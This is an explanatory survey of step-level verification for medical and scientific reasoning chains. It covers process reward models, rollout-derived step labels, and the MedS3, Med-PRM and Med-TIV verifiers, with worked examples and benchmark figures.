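# Step-level verification of scientific and clinical reasoning chains

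## What it means to verify a step, and why science and medicine differ from mathematics

Step-level verification means checking each step of a piece of reasoning instead of judging only the final answer. Researchers took it up because language models now write out how they get from a question to an answer, for example by listing the findings that point to a diagnosis or the bonds that break and form in a chemical reaction. This written sequence of steps is called a reasoning chain. A step verifier judges a single step of the chain, and may be a program, another model or a person.

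A reader can learn little from the final answer about which steps of a reasoning chain to rely on, because a chain can reach the right answer through a wrong step or a wrong answer through steps that are nearly all sound. Researchers developed the basic methods for checking steps on school mathematics problems, and the field still uses the vocabulary from that work.

### Outcome and process supervision

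Outcome supervision trains a model with feedback on its final result only, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school word problems. A model that learned only from whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model that learned to imitate human-written solutions. But when human annotators checked solutions with correct final answers, they found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's solutions, compared with 11.4% of the imitator's. In one problem, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings. One solution said that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", but still reached the correct total of 12 masks for two days.

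Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback. Labelers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, mostly stopping at the first mistake in each. A verifier trained on those marks then chose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem and picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, more often than a verifier trained only on final answers. It also beat that verifier on 60 new questions from an American school chemistry exam (80.0% against 68.9%), a small early sign that the method might carry over to science. The researchers said they did not know how far their results would hold outside mathematics.

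Human labels are expensive, so researchers have since mostly looked for substitutes. One is to have a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the known answer. In mathematics, a stricter option is to get step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier for ordinary written proofs that was trained on such labels.

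### How a process reward model scores a chain

The trained verifier in most of this work is a process reward model, or PRM. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, built one for medical questions and set out the usual form. They cut the chain into steps and put a marker after each. At every marker the model produces a raw score *a* for the token "+", meaning correct, and a raw score *b* for the token "-", meaning incorrect. A softmax turns the pair into a probability, and the probability of "+" is the step's score *r*:

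r = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0, the step scores 0.88. During training each step also carries a label *y*, which is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and training adjusts the model to make the cross-entropy, summed over all the steps, as small as possible:

L = −Σ [ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

A step scored 0.88 adds 0.13 to this sum if it is labelled correct and 2.13 if it is labelled incorrect, so the loss penalises confident errors heavily. An outcome reward model uses the same loss with one score and one label for the whole chain.

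The formula does not define "correct". The model learns to predict the labels it is trained on, so if those labels track something other than correctness, its scores will too.

To compare two chains, the step scores have to become one number. Yun and colleagues take the lowest. Here are two invented chains of four steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Minimum | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
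| Chain A | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Chain B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The minimum rule ranks B well ahead of A because A has one doubtful step. An average would have ranked A first despite that step. Yun and colleagues credit the minimum rule to Lightman and colleagues, whose main results instead use the product of the step scores. The choice made little difference there (78.2% with the product, 77.6% with the minimum). The product does slightly penalize long chains. Ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60 and four such steps to 0.81, while the minimum is 0.95 for both.

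### Choosing answers and counting errors

These scores are often used to pick an answer after a model writes many chains for one question. Majority voting, which papers often call self-consistency, needs no verifier and picks the most common final answer. Best-of-N picks the answer from the chain that the verifier scores highest. Reward-weighted voting adds up the scores of the chains that reach each answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

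Majority voting, best-of-N and reward-weighted voting can select different answers. Suppose a model writes seven chains about a patient with weak legs and bleeding gums. Four end in neuropathy (nerve damage), with scores of 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Two end in scurvy, with 0.60 and 0.55, and one ends in leukaemia, with 0.80. Majority voting returns neuropathy, and best-of-N returns leukaemia because that chain has the highest score. Reward-weighted voting adds up the scores for each diagnosis and returns scurvy, with 1.15 against 0.80 for leukaemia and 0.70 for neuropathy. Uesato and colleagues found weighted voting slightly better than choosing the top-scoring chain, but pointed out that voting depends on matching final answers exactly. Whole numbers are easy to match, but with free-text diagnoses the system must recognise that "scurvy" and "vitamin C deficiency" are the same answer.

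Comparing a verifier's verdicts with the truth about each step tests it more directly than using it to pick answers. Two quantities matter in this comparison: error recall, which is the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags, and the number of false alarms, which are sound steps that it flags as wrong. If 20 steps contain 4 errors and a verifier flags 5 steps, 3 of which are wrong, its error recall is 75% and it has raised 2 false alarms.

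Accuracy alone can hide a verifier's failure to catch errors. About 73% of the labelled steps that Lightman and colleagues collected were correct, so a verifier that approved every step would have agreed with the labelers 73% of the time and caught no errors. The user can catch more errors by setting a stricter threshold for rejecting steps, but this also raises more false alarms. When Lightman and colleagues used their large verifier to label steps for smaller ones, they rejected any step it gave more than a 20% chance of being wrong, because they had noticed that it tended to approve too many steps.

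### What changes outside mathematics

Two people who disagree about a step in mathematics can usually settle it from the question alone. One solution that the verifier of Lightman and colleagues wrongly accepted concerns two bags, each with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match afterwards. There are ten ways for them to match, because Bob can return either of the two balls he now holds of the colour Alice gave him. The solution counts only five, one per colour, a plausible mistake that anyone who counts again will find.

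Wrong steps in mathematics also tend to produce wrong answers, so checking the answer indirectly checks the steps. In Uesato and colleagues' data, for example, a verifier trained only on final answers matched human step labels more often (85%) than it matched the labels it was trained on (77%). They expected feedback on steps and feedback on final answers to differ more in other fields.

Fields also differ in the kinds of check available. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts a programmatic check, which computes whether a step satisfies a rule, with a PRM, which only predicts whether a step is right and which a model in training can learn to game. Mathematics and programming have many checks that compute an answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that many other tasks have no such check, and that scores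 from learned models remain proxies for what people want.

A medical case illustrates most of what step verification lacks outside mathematics. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news account, retells the case from the *Science* study behind MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. Over several months, the patient had fallen repeatedly and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. The patient had a history of gastric bypass surgery and rarely ate fruit. A blood test for vitamin C confirmed the diagnosis of scurvy.

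To check a chain about this patient, a verifier needs facts that are not in the question, such as how bypass surgery affects nutrient absorption. Yun and colleagues argue that a model may not have all such knowledge in its parameters, so their verifier reads retrieved medical documents alongside the chain. The verifier also has to consider the particular patient's circumstances. A textbook would reasonably say that bleeding gums usually mean gum disease, but that generalization is a poor guide for someone who has had this operation and eats this diet.

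The inference also differs in form from a mathematical proof, because no single finding here entails scurvy. Scurvy is the best diagnosis because it explains the whole set of findings better than the alternatives do, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. The quality of a step therefore depends partly on alternatives that the chain may never mention. Without the MAI-DxO system, GPT-5 investigated nerve damage and problems with the autonomic nervous system, ordered a series of tests, and settled on a vague explanation with several causes. Weak legs and falls do suggest nerve damage, so a verifier grading that step by itself might well pass it. The error was failing to account for the gums and teeth, and a step-by-step verifier has no sentence to mark as wrong when the chain leaves something out.

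The minimum rule also fits this kind of reasoning less well, because it treats a chain like a proof in which every step must hold. A good clinician may suspect nerve damage, test for it and drop the idea. Whether the discarded suspicion deserves a low score is a matter of convention, which labelers need to agree on before they start.

Raters may disagree about whether a step is wrong, even in grade-school arithmetic. Uesato and colleagues report a wrong step in 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's solutions, but that figure is an average over raters. It falls to 4.8% if both raters must see an error and rises to 18.0% if one is enough. Physicians judging a differential diagnosis have far more room to differ, and where they do, a step that a verifier marks as a mistake may be wrong only in the opinion of a minority.

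### Four properties of a step

"Correct" covers several things that usually go together in algebra and come apart elsewhere. A step is true if it matches the facts. It is supported if it follows from the case facts, from earlier supported steps or from cited evidence, and a supported step can still be false if that evidence is false. It is plausible if a knowledgeable reader would find it believable, whether or not anything backs it. And it is useful if it moves the chain towards the answer. Some invented steps for the scurvy patient show the combinations:

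| Step | True | Supported | Plausible | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bleeding gums, bruises and a diet with little fruit suggest scurvy." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The patient has fallen repeatedly." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| "The patient takes no vitamin supplements." (The notes are silent on this.) | Unknown | No | Yes | If true |
| "Vitamin C is normal, so scurvy is unlikely." (The laboratory swapped two samples.) | No | Yes | Yes | No |

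The face-mask claim is an odder case. It is false as written, unsupported, and implausible to any reader, but it is useful because the model then multiplies the 6 by 2 in the same sentence and gets the right total.

Different ways of labelling steps measure different properties. Counting how often a model reaches the known answer from a given step measures the step's usefulness, while comparing the step with retrieved literature measures how well it is supported. A general language model that judges a step from memory alone seems likely to reward mainly plausibility, and a fluent writer can make wrong steps plausible.

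Lightman and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. Their labelers called a step positive only if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to check, and made progress. A step that met every condition except progress was neutral. Counting neutral steps as bad instead of good lowered the result only from 78.2% to 77.4%, so the distinction barely mattered for choosing answers in mathematics. It matters more to a doctor who has to act on the chain. The statement about supplements may well be right, but nobody has asked the patient, and someone should if the treatment depends on it.

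### Why right answers are no longer enough

Checking the final diagnosis exposed most of models' failures when they got most hard cases wrong, but they now get many of those cases right. In October 2026 Microsoft AI, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), announced the results of MAI-DxO, which makes one model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom is assigned to dispute the others. On 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. Physicians were right 36% of the time with reference materials and 22% without, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report. On emergency admissions the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The physicians were generalists, and in a real hospital specialists or whole teams would handle cases like the journal's, so the gap over the best human care is probably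 smaller. The system's performance is still high, and a different study in *Science* had a similar result. In that study, which Michigan Public covered in April in *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors.

The accuracy score behind the Microsoft figures depends only on the final diagnosis. In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system starts from a short summary and asks questions or orders tests, and a gatekeeper answers from the full case. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a judge compares it with the true one on a scale of 1 to 5 and counts 4 or 5 as correct. A correct diagnosis based on a misread scan earns the same score as one based on a careful reading. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests.

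Uesato and colleagues looked for wrong steps only among problems with correct final answers because they were worried about errors that checking the final answer against a known one would miss. As final answers improve, these errors make up a larger share of those that remain. In medicine, they can do harm even when the diagnosis is right, because treatment also depends on other facts. For example, a reasoning chain may correctly identify an infection but state without evidence that the patient has no drug allergies.

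The correct answer is often unknown. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. A doctor there will have to decide whether to follow the system's advice without a judge who knows the true diagnosis. The doctor will have only the patient, the test results and whatever reasoning the system has written down.

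## Step labels inferred from multiple-choice exam answers

Most automatic step labels in medicine start from the answer keys to multiple-choice exams. Three question banks are used often, and *MedS3* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes all three. MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams in the United States, China and Taiwan. MedMCQA has more than 194,000 questions from Indian entrance exams and other teaching material. MMLU is a general test of 57 subjects that includes 1,561 medical questions, which researchers use mostly for testing.

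Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, started from exam questions because they are plentiful and their answers are usually objective and accurate. They collected 192,000 questions from the training portions of MedQA and MedMCQA. Expert labels, by contrast, require specialists, quality control and time to settle difficult cases (*MedZERO*, 2026). Exam banks are still in use, and Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MedCoast*, trained a step verifier on about 103,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice.

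The key gives only the right option, though, so researchers need some way to get from it to a label for each step.

### Rollout labels

Step labels are usually inferred from rollouts, which are repeated continuations from a step. *MedPRMBench* (2026) credits the idea to Math-Shepherd, a 2024 system for mathematics. To label step 3 of a six-step chain, a program gives the question and steps 1 to 3 to a model called the completer, which writes N continuations, each ending in an answer option. The program compares these options with the answer key, then repeats the procedure for every other step.

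*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) defines the two common ways to turn the results into a label. If *c* of the N continuations reach the right option:

- hard label = 1 if *c* is at least 1, and 0 otherwise
- soft label = *c* / N

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about a 71-year-old man. It asks which of five tests would most likely confirm his diagnosis, and the correct answer is C, CT angiography of the abdomen (a scan of the blood vessels). After a step that weighs the options, the model's five answers were C, D, E, C and E. Two of the five were correct, so the soft label is 0.4 and the hard label is 1.

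Both labels depend on the completer as well as the step, so the same step could get a different label with a different completer. According to *SCAN* (2025), this is true of rollout labels in general, and a verifier trained on them learns to estimate the completer's chance of reaching the answer from a given step.

### How guessing inflates the labels

Even if a step is no help, the completer can pick the right option by luck. If it guesses evenly among four options, each continuation fails with probability 0.75, so all N fail with probability 0.75^N. The hard label is then 1 with probability 1 − 0.75^N, regardless of the step's content.

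| Continuations | Hard label is 1 (four options) | Hard label is 1 (five options) | Average soft label (four options) | Soft label is 0.5 or more (four options) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68% | 59% | 0.25 | 26% |
| 8 | 90% | 83% | 0.25 | 11% |
| 16 | 99% | 97% | 0.25 | 3% |

Sampling more continuations makes the hard label worse but improves the soft label, because the soft label's average stays at 0.25 and runs of lucky guesses become rarer. With only a few continuations, the soft label is still noisy. In the example of the 71-year-old man, a model guessing among five options would score 0.4 or higher about a quarter of the time.

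Real completers do not guess evenly. One that can rule out two of four options and guesses evenly between the other two will, 94% of the time, produce a hard label of 1 from four continuations. One that is biased towards a particular letter will usually give the same answer, so extra continuations add almost nothing. The table therefore shows a simple case, not a measured error rate, but the problem does occur in practice. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a paper on training a medical reasoning model, reports that complex medical problems often have simple, guessable answers when they come with options.

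Free-text answers mostly prevent lucky guesses. If a blind guess at a diagnosis is right one time in a hundred, eight continuations produce a false hard label of 1 only about 8% of the time. Chen and colleagues converted exam questions to free text for this reason. They dropped questions that were short, that might have several right answers, or that three small models all answered correctly, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rest without options. That left 40,000 of 192,000 questions. One describes a 51-year-old man with worsening breathlessness, an irregular heartbeat and a weakened heart, and asks for the most likely cause. The answer is chronic supraventricular tachycardia, a persistently fast heart rhythm, which a model is unlikely to name by chance.

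Medical conditions have many aliases, which makes answers harder to check, so Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether two answers agreed. They applied this check only to final answers. Rollout labels built on it would contain GPT-4o's errors instead of errors from guessing. GPT-4o's errors are probably fewer but harder to calculate.

### Sound steps that the labels mark wrong

Rollout labelling can also give a good step a 0 because the completer cannot finish the problem. Yun and colleagues give an example from MedQA about a patient with suspected Graves' disease, a thyroid disorder that can affect the eyes. The first two steps of the chain sensibly connect the symptoms to the thyroid. Step 5 then attributes the eye symptoms to an overactive sympathetic nervous system, when they come from an autoimmune reaction in the eye socket, and the chain ends in the wrong option. Rollout labelling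 gave the first two steps low scores as well.

On hard multiple-choice questions, even guessing often fails to produce a correct answer from a sound step. Yun and colleagues called a question hard if an 8-billion-parameter model answered it correctly less than 10% of the time. That is well below the success rate of blind guessing among four or five options, so the model must be favoring a particular wrong option. If a continuation from a sound step succeeds 10% of the time, four continuations all fail 66% of the time, and eight all fail 43% of the time. Yun and colleagues found that rollout labels agreed poorly with medical experts on these hard questions.

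With hard labels, increasing N, the number of continuations, therefore means that fewer sound steps are marked wrong but more bad steps are marked correct by luck. With a stronger completer, fewer sound steps would be marked wrong too, but the completer may also recover from bad steps. In Yun and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o4-mini got 94% of four-option MedQA questions right. A completer that accurate could presumably reach the right option despite many wrong steps, and nearly every step would then be marked correct.

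### MedS3: searching a tree and penalizing lost value

Jiang and colleagues' MedS3 (2025) is the most developed attempt to repair rollout labels while still relying on known answers. It is a small system, built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It starts from about 8,000 training examples, drawn from 16 datasets that also cover tasks such as diagnosis and extracting drug doses. The selection favours questions that are difficult for the model, excluding those it always answers correctly and limiting those it never answers correctly to at most a third of the examples.

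For each question the model builds a tree whose branches are alternative chains. The method is Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four operations:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the top, the program moves to the child step with the highest value of *v* + 2√(ln *n*ₚ / *n*), where *v* is the step's current value, *n* is how often the search has visited it and *n*ₚ is how often it has visited the parent. The second term steers the search towards neglected branches.
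2. **Expansion.** The model writes three candidate next steps. If the current value is at least 0.9, it goes straight to an answer, and after a wrong answer it may reconsider once.
3. **Rollout.** The model answers immediately from the new step, several times over, and the share of right answers becomes the step's value. A step at depth *k* gets 15/*k* attempts, with a minimum of three.
4. **Backpropagation.** Each earlier step's value becomes the average of its old value and the visit-weighted value of its children. A step at 0.2 whose only child scores 0.4 rises to 0.3.

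Backpropagation helps with sound early steps, because a success further down the tree raises their value. But the rollouts are weaker evidence than full continuations, because the model has to answer without writing any more reasoning. At depth 1 it makes 15 attempts, and random guessing among five options would get at least one right 96% of the time.

Answers are easy to check because every task has a closed answer. The evaluation program takes the text after the last "The answer is", if necessary adding those words and having the model complete them. For multiple-choice questions, it compares the first character of that text with the answer key. For other tasks, it checks whether the model's answer contains the correct phrase in lower case, so it would also accept an answer that lists several possibilities, including the correct one.

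The new part is the label, which Jiang and colleagues call "soft dual-sided". They objected that an ordinary rollout label only looks forward: a wrong step can still lead to the right answer if the steps before it were good. Their label also looks back. If a step's value *v*ᵢ is lower than the value before it, they subtract whatever loss remains after the next step:

adjusted value = *v*ᵢ − max(0, *v*ᵢ₋₁ − *v*ᵢ₊₁)

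If the value did not fall, they leave it alone. They then round up to a whole number, so any positive value becomes 1 and anything else becomes 0. Despite the name, the verifier trains on plain 0s and 1s. Some invented values show the effect:

| Value before | This step | Next step | Adjusted value | Hard label | Dual-sided label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
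| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

The label correctly rejects the collapse in the first row and accepts the detour in the second, but it also accepts the milder damage in the third. In the last row, the model guesses among four options throughout, and every step passes because comparing a step with earlier ones helps only when the value had room to fall.

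Jiang and colleagues also discard trees in which every branch ends correctly or every branch ends wrongly. This keeps the worst false negatives out of the verifier's training data, but it also excludes all questions the model cannot solve at all.

### What the MedS3 verifier achieved

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on eleven benchmarks, which include the three exam banks. Accuracy, in percent:

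| | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU medical | Average of all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 57.4 | 72.5 | 59.0 |
| MedS3 model, one answer | 67.1 | 61.6 | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| Majority voting, 32 chains | 67.6 | 63.5 | 76.6 | 70.8 |
| Best-of-N with the verifier, 32 chains | 73.0 | 67.3 | 79.6 | 73.1 |

Most of the gain over the original model came from training it on its own successful chains. The verifier added 2.3 points over majority voting on average, and 5.3 on MedQA. A verifier trained on ordinary hard labels instead averaged 70.0, slightly below majority voting. On MedXpert, a harder exam outside the training data, the verifier raised the score only from 16.2% to 16.4%.

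These figures measure how often the verifier picks a right answer, and there is less evidence about the steps themselves. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate chains with correct final answers for reasonableness, coherence and ease of understanding, and MedS3 scored highest among four models. Such a rating may mostly reflect plausibility. They acknowledge that rollout value is not the best measure of a step and say they want to add human evaluation.

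The MedS3 verifier learned from one model's rollouts, and when Zhong and colleagues later tested it on chains from other models, it helped with only some of them. On multiple-choice questions from familiar datasets, best-of-N with the verifier beat majority voting for Qwen3-8B (59.8% against 54.9%) and Gemma-2-9B (46.8% against 35.9%). For OLMo-3-7B it did worse than majority voting (37.1% against 41.6%), and on unfamiliar exams the gap grew to almost ten points.

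Their own system changes the label again by merging steps that mean nearly the same thing into a single tree. It scores each step on the share of chains below it that end correctly and on its progress towards the nearest correct answer. The second score worked better as a training signal. It needs only one correct chain, so a lucky guess can still count, but the verifier learns by comparing alternative next steps for the same question, which should cancel some of the luck they share. Results were mixed here too. With Llama 3.1 8B, best-of-N selection using the new verifier was right on 53.0% of the familiar multiple-choice questions, against 57.3% for majority voting.

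### Steps that the answer key cannot reach

Better sampling does not help with a step that has no bearing on which answer option is chosen. For example, a question might ask which bacterium is causing a patient's pneumonia, and the chain might mention a dangerously wrong antibiotic dose. The continuations will still reach the right bacterium, so the dose will get the label "correct". A true but irrelevant remark gets the same label for the same reason.

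Incorrect medical reasoning can also lead to the correct option. For example, CT angiography of the abdomen can confirm either a blocked intestinal artery or an aortic aneurysm. If a step settles on the wrong one of these diagnoses, every continuation from it could still choose the scan, giving the step a perfect soft label of 1. *Gazal-R1* calls this false positive verification and mentions a study in which GPT-4V diagnosed skin lesions correctly but failed to recognise that two lesions, photographed from different angles, were the same condition.

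Some exam questions require almost no reasoning. One training example in *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) is a question about whose work on the radical cure of hernia immortalised his name, with William Halsted and Eduardo Bassini among the options. A rollout label on any step written before the answer mostly measures whether the model has memorised the name. The same dataset contains open-ended cases with scoring criteria. In one case, about a patient with a pulsating mass in the upper arm, a response earns credit for recommending surgery to remove the aneurysm and replace the section of artery with a graft, and separately for justifying the graft material by the patient's small veins.

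## Checking clinical steps against retrieved guidelines and literature

A verifier could look up the dosing guideline to catch a wrong antibiotic dose that checking against the answer key would miss. Yun and colleagues' verifier, Med-PRM, works roughly this way. It relies on retrieval, an automatic search for relevant passages in a collection of documents.

### One question through Med-PRM

The exam question about suspected Graves' disease shows how the system works. A 46-year-old woman has had double vision and eye pain for two weeks. She is sweating and losing weight, her thyroid gland is enlarged and her eyes protrude. The question asks what is most likely causing her eye complaints. The right option is a build-up of glycosaminoglycans (long sugar molecules) in the eye socket. A tempting wrong option is overactivity of the sympathetic nerves to the muscle that lifts the upper eyelid.

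Med-PRM's training data contain 11,678 questions, most of them from MedQA. Each goes through the same stages:

1. A language model writes 16 chains. Yun and colleagues drop any with fewer than three or more than nine steps. They also keep no more correct chains than incorrect ones, or two if that is more.
2. A search program uses the question plus a correct chain as its query. It fetches 100 passages from each of four collections: clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, the clinical reference work StatPearls and a set of texts on rare diseases. A second model ranks all 400 and keeps the best 32.
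3. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, acts as an LLM judge. It receives the passages, the question, the chain and the right answer, and labels each step 1 or 0. The labels for the whole training set cost about $20.
4. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to predict these labels. Its input holds up to 3,072 tokens of retrieved text (very roughly 2,300 words), followed by the question and the chain. It does not get the right answer.

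One of the chains for the Graves' question ends in the wrong option. Yun and colleagues show four of its six steps with the labels they received:

| Step | Rollout soft label | Med-PRM judge | Medical experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The symptoms point to a disease affecting several body systems. | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. The eye signs are typical of the protruding eyes seen in thyroid disease. | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
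| 5. Sympathetic overactivity is the likely cause of the eye complaints. | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. It retracts the eyelids, and as a result the eyes cannot converge. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the retrieved passage, sympathetic overactivity can retract the eyelids in any kind of hyperthyroidism, but double vision, red eyes and protruding eyes are signs of an eye socket disease that occurs only in Graves' disease. This is enough to reject step 5. Step 6 is half right because the overactivity explains the retracted eyelids, but a label of 0 or 1 cannot record partial correctness. The passage rules out the wrong option, but it does not mention glycosaminoglycans, so it does not establish the right one.

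In a second example, the trained verifier scores a chain without being given the answer. The patient has too much amniotic fluid, and the first four steps analyse her findings sensibly. Step 5 then attributes this to a posterior urethral valve, a blockage in the fetus's urinary tract. According to a retrieved document, this blockage leads to too little fluid, because it obstructs the flow of urine. Med-PRM scored the chain highly up to step 4 and sharply lower from step 5, while a verifier trained on rollout labels and given no documents scored steps 5 and 6 fairly highly. This kind of error is the easiest for retrieval to catch, because one sentence in the literature directly contradicts one step.

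### How much the documents add

Yun and colleagues trained versions of the verifier with and without retrieval and had each pick the best of 64 chains per question (best-of-N). The full Med-PRM, with retrieval, averaged 72.4% over seven benchmarks. Verifiers trained on rollout labels averaged 69.0% with soft labels and 67.5% with hard labels. The version without retrieval beat both rollout-trained verifiers, and adding retrieved documents improved it further.

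Yun and colleagues plot the version without retrieval only as a curve, without giving its scores, so it is hard to tell exactly how much the documents contribute. Their contribution must be less than the 3.4-point gain from soft rollout labels to Med-PRM, because some of that gain came from replacing rollouts with an LLM judge. The comparison with and without retrieval also seems to add documents to both the labelling and the verifier's input. If so, it cannot show whether they matter more for making the labels or for using the verifier.

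### A labelling judge that sees the right answer

Because the judge is given the right answer, it does not have to solve the question, and it can credit sound early steps in a chain that later goes wrong. On a small sample of 180 steps, its labels matched those of medical experts better than rollout labels did.

But Yun and colleagues also told the judge to give 0 to any explanation that does not match the right answer. A true statement that favours a wrong option, such as that sympathetic overactivity retracts the eyelids, could easily get a 0 under that rule. To that extent, the label measures whether a step leads towards the answer, as rollout labels do.

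The published labelling prompt describes the task as assessing "wrong solutions", and Yun and colleagues do not say whether they changed it for chains that reach the correct answer. A judge may be lenient with a chain's steps when its input shows that the final answer is right, and the verifier's training data would then contain few steps labelled as bad in such chains.

The finished verifier also has less information than the judge had. When the passages do not settle a point, the judge can use the answer key, so the smaller model is trained on a label that nothing in its input explains. It will probably learn to rely on its memory instead of the documents.

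Steps can also be labelled without the answer, as Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) did in *PRO-Step* for general-knowledge questions that a model answers by searching Wikipedia. Their judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, was given only the question and the chain up to the step being judged, including any retrieved passages. It assessed whether each step was logical and whether the passages supported it. They labelled 31,728 chains this way and kept the steps after an error because a model can recover from a bad search by trying another. The method may not carry over to medicine, where the judge would need enough specialist knowledge to notice errors that the passages do not cover.

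### Queries from correct and random chains

Med-PRM's search query contains a correct reasoning chain during training. At inference, it isn't known which chains are correct, so Yun and colleagues build the query from a randomly chosen chain. The verifier therefore trains with passages about the right diagnosis but may later have to work with passages about a wrong one.

Their accuracy figures suggest roughly how often this happens. A single chain from Llama 3.1 8B is wrong on about 31% of four-option MedQA questions and on 64% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The query therefore usually comes from a mistaken chain on the journal's cases, where a verifier also has the most errors to catch.

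A mistaken chain can still be a good query, though. To refute the claim about the posterior urethral valve, the search has to find a passage about that valve, and a correct chain might never mention it. The mismatch could therefore help with some errors and hurt with others. Yun and colleagues' ablation does not vary the query, so the net effect is unknown. Running a separate query for each doubtful claim would avoid much of the problem.

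### Med-TIV: searching while judging

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, built Med-TIV, a verifier that can search medical literature while it checks a reasoning chain. It writes an analysis of the question and the chain, and when it needs a fact, it writes a search query. The search program returns the three most relevant passages from about 24 million snippets of PubMed abstracts and medical textbooks. The verifier adds these to its input and continues the analysis, searching again as often as needed. It then gives the whole chain a verdict of 1 if it contains no errors or 0 if it contains any, so only the written analysis indicates which step is wrong.

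In one example, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears and hearing loss a week after his first chemotherapy, and the task is to explain how the drug responsible works against the cancer. The chain attributes the symptoms to taxanes, drugs that stabilise microtubules (part of the cell's skeleton). Med-TIV identifies cisplatin as a common treatment for this cancer, searches for its side effects, confirms that it can damage hearing, and rejects the chain because cisplatin works by cross-linking DNA. The search confirmed one step in this argument, but Med-TIV had already identified the drug without retrieved evidence.

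Med-TIV learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes its more successful attempts more likely. The reward for an attempt is a product:

R = R_c × R_f

R_c is 1 if the verdict matches the chain's label and 0 otherwise. R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format, 0.25 if its only error is having too many answer tags, and 0 if it breaks the format in other ways. The program compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same chain. If six of eight attempts receive 1 and the other two receive 0, the average is 0.75, so the six count as +0.25 each and the two as −0.75 each.

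If all eight get the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore filter the training data before each round, keeping only chains on which the rewards differ, until they have 20,000. This removes chains that the verifier always or never judges correctly, but it rarely removes chains on which the verifier guesses, because eight coin flips all agree less than 1% of the time.

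Zhang and colleagues then used the verifier to choose answers. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, wrote up to 32 chains per question, and they took a majority vote among the chains that Med-TIV passed. Accuracy, in percent:

| | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU medical | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one answer | 61.0 | 56.6 | 77.0 | 12.2 |
| With MedS3 | 64.9 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 12.9 |
| With Med-PRM | 70.0 | 62.4 | 81.0 | 13.5 |
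| With Med-TIV | 75.3 | 64.7 | 85.6 | 16.0 |

Med-TIV's reported gains of 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on MedXpertQA are relative to the starting accuracy. In percentage points, they are 14.3 and 3.9. Majority voting alone accounts for 5.4 of the 14.3 points on MedQA. When the larger Qwen2.5-32B generated the reasoning chains, Med-TIV beat majority voting by only 0.7 points.

The comparison with Med-PRM also needs care. Zhang and colleagues gave Med-PRM the same document collection and the same three passages per search as Med-TIV, which makes the comparison of methods fairer but takes away the guidelines Med-PRM had used in training.

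Med-TIV also needs fewer chains, reaching 72.1% on MedQA with four per question, while Med-PRM needed 32 to reach 70.0%. This is an eightfold reduction in the number of chains generated, but the reduction in total computation must be smaller because Med-TIV writes an analysis and may run several searches for every chain it judges, whereas Med-PRM only outputs scores.

Search seems to contribute little. In a separate test on MedQA, a version of Med-TIV trained by reinforcement learning without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 61.0% to 69.6%, and adding search raised the score to 70.5%. With AlphaMed, a medical model, the scores were 76.1% without search and 77.1% with it. Med-TIV apparently learned mostly to judge chains from memory.

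### Where Med-TIV's labels come from

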